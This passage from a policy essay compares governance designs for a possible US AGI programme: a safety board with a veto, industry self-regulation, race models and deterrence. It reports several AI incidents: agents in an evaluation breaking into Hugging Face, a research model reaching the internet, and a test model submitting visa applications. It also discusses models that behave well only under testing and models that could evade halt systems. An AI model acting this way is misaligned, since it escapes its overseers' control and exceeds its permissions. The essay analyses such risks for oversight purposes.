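The DNFSB has no veto. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the energy secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation in writing. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then makes a final decision and must explain it to Congress. If the threat is imminent or severe, the president decides. Secretaries sometimes reject recommendations. The Department of Energy (2021) used this procedure to report its final decision on a recommendation about nuclear safety requirements.

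The law also entitles the DNFSB to "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites and their information, but the department has recently withheld some information. In April, the DNFSB (2026) complained to the energy secretary about unresolved requests. In July, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that it had lost its longstanding access to a regular call on which officials and weapons sites discuss safety problems. The department explicitly denied eight requests in six months, according to an account posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organization. As a result, the board couldn't evaluate equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Neugeboren (2026) reported that the board also couldn't get schedules of highly hazardous activities.

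These refusals are a good argument for a veto. An advisory board that can't get information can complain to Congress, but the work goes on. A board whose approval the program needs can refuse to vote until it sees the test results.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has binding authority over civilian reactors, and Hastings-Woodhouse calls it perhaps the closest comparison to her proposed board. Congress created the NRC in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC's legal powers haven't kept it independent of the White House. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair, required White House review of draft rules and gave some of the agency's authority to the Energy Department.

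Future boards will have less legal protection. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had kept presidents from firing members of independent agencies at will (WYSU, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the ruling covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. It would almost certainly cover a board that could order a government program to stop.

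Hastings-Woodhouse published her design nine months before the ruling. Her board could still exist, but the president could fire anyone who voted no. The Senate would have to confirm the replacements, which would at least slow the president down. A purely advisory board might fall outside the ruling, so Congress may have to choose between giving members the power to stop the program and protecting them from being fired.

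Finding good board members would be hard. Nuclear safety is an established profession, but people disagree about what counts as expertise in catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts in AI safety. She would therefore choose members for their knowledge of these risks rather than their general research record. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and the Pentagon's testing organizations.

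This would produce a better-informed board, but critics, including a president who wanted to discredit it, could easily call it stacked. In the same survey, experts who knew the concepts tended to think the risks were greater. They may be right, and their knowledge may have convinced them. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers, and the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

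Seats might also stay empty. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the nuclear board hadn't had all five members since before the COVID-19 emergency, and in January 2025 it fell below the three it needs for a quorum. By late October it had one member, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). There are plenty of nuclear safety experts, so the vacancies probably have more to do with politics than with a shortage of candidates.

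The weapons sites can keep working when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has empty seats, but an AI program that needed four votes out of five would have to stop as soon as two seats were empty. The president would then be under great pressure to fill them with whoever was available and willing to vote yes.

### Who weighs the cost of delay

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to questions of technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. It could halt a model, but it couldn't decide how to use AI against a rival or whether to negotiate with one. Those decisions would belong to the wider government and the program's geopolitics division.

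This leaves nobody to weigh safety against delay. The board is supposed to judge a model the same way whether the nearest rival is two years behind or already building on stolen weights. If it looks only at the program's own models, it can't consider what the rival might build during a pause.

She concedes that there is no "bright line" between technical safety and strategy, and that worries about competition could affect how much risk the members tolerate. This seems unavoidable, because any limit on risk includes a judgment about how much harm delay would do. Regulators who accept one expected meltdown in 10,000 years, rather than one in a million years, have decided that the additional safety isn't worth the cost. The AI board would make a similar judgment when it set its limits, even if it never discussed China.

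Congress made the energy secretary responsible for weighing the harm from delay when the DNFSB makes a recommendation. Under the U.S. Code, if the secretary finds that carrying out the recommendation would interfere with the annual requirements for the nuclear stockpile, the secretary can report that to the president and Congress instead of carrying it out. An AI program could have a similar rule that let the president override the board, but only in writing and with an explanation to a few members of Congress. The board would lose its absolute veto, but everyone involved would know who had accepted the risk.

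Elected officials have addressed delays in licensing civilian reactors by changing the regulator itself. The government recently ordered the NRC to overhaul its licensing rules, partly to speed up decisions. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independent oversight. A secret AI program couldn't rely on the public to notice such damage.

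Hastings-Woodhouse proposes using diplomacy to address the problem of delay. If the board confirms a serious danger and expects a long pause, she wants the United States to tell China that the American program has stopped, ideally provide evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. Meanwhile, researchers at a national laboratory would develop ways to check both sides' compliance. One proposal is to build controls into AI chips, and she cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. A program with a four-month lead would lose it long before then, unless China agreed to stop without being able to check. China would also have to believe that the warning wasn't a trick to slow it down.

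The pause could be very long, because nobody may be able to write the safety case that would end it. The technical team can argue that a weak model lacks the skills to do serious harm. Testers could check this with what Hastings-Woodhouse calls limit evals, such as a test of whether the model can guide an amateur through designing and deploying a biological weapon. Once a model has such skills, the team has to show that it won't misuse them, even though it may behave well in tests only because it recognizes them as tests. A thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or a mathematical proof of safety could in principle show this. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers can't yet produce a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025.

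She accepts that the program has to stop if it needs a safety case to proceed and nobody can write one, and she says her rules would delay AGI until the science improves. She wants the program to put a lot of money and effort into that science and be ready to wait.

Like Aschenbrenner, Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government program could keep to strict limits more easily than competing companies could. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. But the program would still be racing China, and a government that started the program to win might refuse to create a board that would probably stop it. If Congress created the board anyway, its members might have to keep voting no for years, under a president who could fire them at any time.

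## The case for leaving development to companies under government supervision

Some people would rather have no government program. Companies would keep building the most capable AI, and the government would help guard it, test it and buy it. Supporters expect a state program to be slow and to lose the benefit of competition, and they worry about how much power its leaders would hold. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted also worried about whether the government could keep up.

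Each company, rather than a single body, would decide how much speed to give up for security and control. Officials would influence those decisions through contracts, tests and whatever laws Congress passed.

### Competition, openness and the power of one person

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Thierer thinks officials would then have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He would rather leave those choices to markets, where firms try different ideas and competition shows which ones work.

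Suppose one lab pursues ever larger models and another pursues smaller ones that reason for longer. If both are free to continue, the country soon learns which approach works better. A single program that chose the wrong approach might not find out until China overtook it.

This argument is good on speed but weaker on safety. A company that sells a bad product loses customers, and its competitors learn from the mistake. But if a company loses control of a system, or a spy copies its weights, most of the harm falls on other people. Competition does little to prevent such failures and may encourage them. Thierer suggests that generally applicable regulations would be a more sensible way to deal with the risks than public ownership. That may be right, but a rule barring labs from training a certain kind of model until it passes a test would also be a political decision about which systems get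 built.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object mainly to secrecy. Chessen is a former diplomat who works on the geopolitics of AGI at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a large national effort modeled on the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

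Their first reason is public trust. They write that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost the public's trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. They expect people to distrust a secret, military AI program in the same way, and they think such a program would also concentrate power in a few hands.

Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win the race such a program would encourage. Advanced AI needs enormous data centers and power supplies, and China is very good at building both. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its annual growth in power generation is five times that of the United States. American limits on chip exports help, but they think China can partly make up for the limits by using large numbers of older chips.

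Finally, they compare AGI to a general-purpose technology, which is useful in many fields and most benefits the country that applies it most widely. They don't believe it would be a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest simply by existing. If they are right, restricting the knowledge would slow American companies and hospitals more than it would slow China. But widespread use in hospitals wouldn't matter much if superintelligence would be decisive within a short time, as Aschenbrenner argues.

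Apollo is an awkward model for putting companies in charge, because President Kennedy set the goal and the deadline, NASA ran the program, and contractors built what NASA ordered. Chessen and Martell also disagree with Thierer about how well the market explores alternatives. They think private investment is heavily biased toward one family of generative models, and they want public money for other approaches in case China succeeds with one of them. They also want the government to protect expensive models from theft, so even their open program would keep some things secret.

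In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, but she isn't reassured by private control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she points out that the heads of the leading AI companies also decide as individuals to release models that other people could eventually use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is a reason to slow the companies down and gives little support to leaving them alone.

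Having several companies offers some protection against a takeover, because anyone who misused one powerful system would face others of similar strength. It offers less protection against accidents. If each of five labs independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. A single program with the same 2 percent chance would carry about a fifth of that risk, although a program racing China in secret might well have a higher chance than any of the five labs.

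### What the government can require now

Current American policy is close to leaving development to companies. When the White House announced two measures on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

One measure was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The name is confusing because federal agencies are supposed to use it for AI in general, not only for superintelligence, and it doesn't give any official more power over the technology.

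The other was an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump has called it "morally binding", a term people usually use for promises that courts won't enforce. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An earlier order, signed in June, only encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

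Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and former AI czar David Sacks as members.

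The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started its 120-day clock, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so it has until about February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One part will cover cyberattacks and the protection of essential services, another biological threats and civilian technology that people could use to cause harm, and a third "model control and accountability". Staying ahead is therefore part of the task force's mission, while it has asked for advice on control.

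Its practical work so far concerns information. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, but they didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

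It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The task force has no statutory authority, so it would have to rely on its members' existing powers. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which might cover a firm that broke a public promise about safety. The Pentagon can stop buying from a firm it distrusts. The members could use these powers to punish a company afterwards, but the task force can't order a lab to delay a training run or decide for the lab whether the danger justifies the delay.

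### A bill that works through Pentagon contracts

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make some reporting compulsory for companies with defense AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill as a way to use the Defense Department's purchasing power before Congress passes broader AI regulation.

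The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who has access to the weights, and whether their systems have evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of determining that they were material.

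A weakness of the seven-day rule is that the seven days might not start for weeks when the evidence is ambiguous. A company whose control team was split over 6 suspicious trials out of 200, as in the earlier example, could say in good faith that it didn't yet know whether the problem was material. The Pentagon would then hear about the clearest cases first and the ambiguous ones last, if at all.

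Even so, the bill would give the government much more information about leak risk and loss-of-control risk than a voluntary accord does, though it wouldn't settle how to respond. Vincent describes reporting requirements and voluntary guidance, neither of which would stop a training run. The Pentagon could threaten to cancel a contract, but it badly wants the product. In May it signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, and Gillibrand complained that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful systems without "commonsense guardrails".

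Contracts also bind only companies that sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic was not part of the May agreements after a dispute over limits on how the military could use its models. If a company in that position had less than $100 million in defense AI work, the new rules might not apply to it, however capable its models were.

### OpenAI as its own balancing body

Companies therefore still decide for themselves when to slow down, and OpenAI had to do so twice in the late summer and fall of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both developments as reasons for caution. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,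 its main safety policy, a model at that level needs strong safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

OpenAI announced the first slowdown on August 18. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The company also moved resources toward safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

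By September 11, however, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This shows how quickly a company can go from worrying about a model to running out of computing power because so many customers are using it. The release was not necessarily careless, since the safeguards may have been ready by then.

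The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Unlike the August slowdown, which was partly a response to what a model might be able to do, this pause followed an actual containment failure.

OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. This arrangement is close to the single command that Harris and Harris favor, with the advisory group roughly in the role of the ombudsman. It has the same weakness, because the managers who make the final decision are also responsible for keeping the company ahead of its competitors.

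Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have needed a safety case before it let the work restart, so the pause could have lasted far longer than eleven days.

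OpenAI described its new controls in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover three stages:

- During research, models train with no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses.
- Before staff can use a model, it has to pass a review. OpenAI tests whether it follows its developers' intentions and then monitors its behavior closely.
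- Before release, there is another review, with more attention to misuse by customers.

OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The reviews resemble the checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, except that the company assesses its own work. The halt system is faster than anything she proposed, and it would be very useful against a model that was caught misbehaving. But the 35 seconds cover only the time between the order and the stop. A model that hides what it is doing could have hours or days before anyone gives the order, and the people who have to give it may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

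Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI has a separate governance document meant to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and it covers loss of control, security and incident response. The company acknowledges that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so it could drop them. Testing its claim that a halt takes 35 seconds would require access to its systems, as would finding out what the research model did online in September. Companies can choose to grant such access, as Anthropic did to some extent when METR reviewed its claims about risk in October. But OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree that it had fixed the problem before it resumed training.

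### Rivalry between companies, and spies

Critics of this arrangement, including Aschenbrenner, think competition will gradually make each company less cautious. A lab that stops suffers all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit if the delay prevents a disaster.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. The company stopped its most important work twice in two months, though no law or agreement with its competitors required it to. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for the six months that a serious control problem might take to fix, because eleven days is a small part of almost any lead.

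OpenAI doesn't seem to think it could continue like this alone. Siddiqui reported that Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competing labs, although agreement could be difficult. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also includes a provision for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wouldn't need that provision if it expected to keep the same standards whatever its competitors did.

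More recently, OpenAI proposed common rules. Each time AI reached an agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It left open where the first threshold should be and what a lab would have to do to pass.

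Those details matter most because they determine how much speed each lab gives up. If the labs settle them among themselves, everyone making the decision will profit from going faster. If the government settles them, companies will still do the building, but an official will have to decide how much delay a given risk justifies. Thierer prefers general regulation to ownership, but regulation requires the same judgment. Whoever writes it has to make the tradeoffs that a program's leaders would otherwise make, and make them in advance, which Aschenbrenner thought nobody could do well.

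The other objection is that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service by itself. Supporters can reply that the government could help guard the labs without running them, as Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to do. The Pentagon could also make good security a condition of its contracts. Banks presented his bill partly as a response to adversaries trying to steal American AI, but a report filed 72 hours after a theft comes too late to get the weights back.

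This reply is right about who should guard the labs, but it doesn't address how much security slows research. A company that adopts strict vetting and secure buildings on its own falls behind competitors that don't, so rivalry weakens security in the same way it weakens control. The government could require the same protections from every lab, or pay for them, and let the companies compete on everything else. The voluntary accord does neither. Even a binding version would apply only to companies within reach of American law, and a lab in China could catch up while those companies spent time on vetting and construction.

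## The case that no body can strike the balance during a race

A single command, an independent board and a supervised industry would all depend on someone who is willing to slow down while a rival is close. Some people doubt that anyone would be. If a government starts a program to beat China, they expect it to appoint people who want to win, replace those who get in the way, and lower its safety standards whenever China catches up. If they are right, the design of the balancing body hardly matters, and the only real remedy is to end the race.

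Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how this could happen. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead because the risk of holding back is greater. Even if an excellent safety board produced the 10 percent estimate, that estimate would have to exceed 20 percent to change the decision.

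### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this pressure into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and cutting precautions makes a team faster. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). When µ is large, differences in capability are usually too big for a weaker team to overcome by taking risks.
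- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e.

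Suppose two teams, America and China, have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, and each knows the other's capability. If America chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4. China can then choose 0.19, score 0.41 and win. China accepts the resulting 19 percent chance of success because an American success is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, America has to cut its safety level to 0.3. It then scores 0.6, which China could match only by taking no precautions, and wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

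In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, America could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent. China could still win by setting its own safety level below 0.3, but it would gain nothing. It values an American success at one half, so a 60 percent chance of one is also worth 0.3 to it.

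If enmity is again 1 and the American program has a board that insists on complete safety, America's score falls to −0.1. China can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster drops from 70 percent to just over 30 percent. But a government with an enmity of 1 values a Chinese victory at zero, and would prefer the 30 percent chance of success it had without the board. It therefore has a strong reason not to create the board, or to abolish it when China gets close.

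### More teams, more enmity and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster across all possible capabilities. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these results:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
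| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. The effect of the number of teams gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American labs. If all teams know each other's capabilities, going from five bitter rivals to two would reduce the danger from 83 to 67 percent. But a merger might turn a commercial rivalry into a national one. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face about the same danger as two teams with an enmity of 1, so the extra hostility could cancel the benefit.

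Adding teams generally increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the danger from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader who learns that a rival is just behind will cut precautions. This is a problem for Harris and Harris, who want classified intelligence to inform the balancing function. But no government could choose to know nothing, and the model's authors note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The model also leaves out false beliefs about a rival, such as the wartime fear of a German bomb.

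These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by taking risks. With two fully informed teams and an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 5 reduces the danger from 67 to 19 percent. Some control work may slow a program almost not at all, since an AI model that follows instructions is also more useful to the program's own researchers. The race model also leaves out theft, sabotage and binding agreements, though the paper suggests that agreements could help teams escape the race.

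Another assumption, which matters even more for governments, is that no team considers a disaster worse than the worst possible defeat, because the model caps both enmity and the harm of a disaster at 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing, both race. If they think it would do enough harm, both pause without having to trust each other. In between, the result may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it, which is the outcome an American safety board should fear most.

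Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite expert statements and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which did some of that polling and campaigns for a prohibition. Public opinion in the United States is weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, and even weaker evidence of what China's leaders would do. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

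### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons not to race. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that rival governments understand this. If so, China would see an American program as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the program finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the work to keep up, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

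They consider three ways a program might avoid this danger:

- China might not realize what is at stake. But then there is no race to win.
- The program might stay secret. They think its data centers and power use would give it away.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race is so close that America has no lead to spend on safety.

A program that survived all this could still lose control of its AI. The AI would have to improve extremely quickly to overwhelm every other military before anyone could respond, and control methods that worked on earlier versions might fail on it. If the methods did work, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

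This is a good argument against a program that openly seeks military dominance. It is weaker against one with smaller aims, and Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. However, China might not believe that the program was limited to that.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. So they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

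The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the conclusion changes with them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. A president who felt sure that American scientists could control a superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly.

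### Sabotage and deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a crash program to provoke China, but they have little faith in treaties. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale AI at the time. They point out that an American superintelligence would threaten China whether or not the Americans kept control of it, so they expect China to disable the program before it builds one.

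China could start by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that engineers might blame bad luck. If that didn't work, China could openly attack the data centers or their power plants, first with hackers and eventually with missiles. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

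"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government has little reason to gamble on a project that it expects a rival to wreck. The paper argues that the standoff already exists and proposes making it more stable by warning clearly what would trigger an attack and building data centers far from cities.

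This would make some of a balancing body's security measures dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years, drive away foreign researchers and make an attack more likely. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, and even cite MAIM, but they want the tightest security possible and an American program that sabotages its rivals first.

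China might not attack at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. By then, an attack might come too late, so deterrence could fail when it was most needed.

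These authors agree that a race is dangerous but disagree about what should replace it. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects, and they expect it to need little enforcement because neither side would gain by cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes forbidding the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, and admits that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is bent on racing yet, and want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others rather than provoke China.

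Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. They would let countries keep competing over chips, drones and the everyday use of AI, and threaten only countries that try to dominate through superintelligence. But they also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves ordinary customers.

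### A ban in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to stop the American side of the race. Their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would bar any "person or entity", presumably including a government program, from developing or deploying superintelligence. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is broad enough that it might cover systems companies already sell.

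The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law.

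The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. Under the ban, the US would resemble the board in the race model that insists on complete safety. China could then win while skipping fewer safety precautions, which would make everyone safer, but few members of Congress are likely to accept a Chinese victory for that reason.

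### Promises, leads and verification

Harris and Harris reply that rivals won't keep promises that nobody can check. They write that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Russia secretly broke a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, and several sources told them that China won't discuss its nuclear buildup. They call any agreement that relies on trusting China a "non-starter". The Russian example is less discouraging than they suggest, though, because the United States discovered the violations, even if it couldn't get Russia to comply.

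Their other reply is that a longer lead gives the program more time to work on control. In the race model, if China's capability were 0.2 instead of 0.6, America's lead would be 0.7 and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 30 percent. But the Harrises want to lengthen the lead partly by disrupting Chinese projects, which would probably also increase enmity. If sabotage widened a lead from 0.3 to 0.5 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, making disaster more likely despite the longer lead. A real program might also use its lead to pull further ahead rather than to improve safety.

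Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a program can keep the option of stopping if it starts research on verifying agreements early. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no such physical trace in a data center. She suggests researching whether power use could reveal unauthorized runs, and designing chips that work only with a license or cannot be connected into large clusters. Sandia National Laboratories could host the project outside the program's strictest secrecy, which would let foreign scientists take part. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to monitor underground nuclear explosions.

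The two sides differ less here than they seem to. Harris and Harris also want the program to support tamper-proof monitoring on chips, although they expect it to take years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends both extending the American lead and building a data center that outsiders could fully verify. The danger is that the program will fund these tools but its leaders will never believe they are far enough ahead to use them.

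Inspections also have to reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would be fairly easy with a superintelligence project because it would need enormous, distinctive data centers. But they concede it would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a secret project from ordinary commercial work if both used the same company's data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. Both countries would first have to trust the inspector.

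A trial could settle part of this argument. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data center, and another would try to find it without learning how the permitted models work. If the inspectors usually succeeded, the Harrises would lose much of their case against an agreement, because they object to relying on trust, not to technical enforcement. If the inspectors were still failing after years of work, a treaty would depend almost entirely on each side keeping its word.

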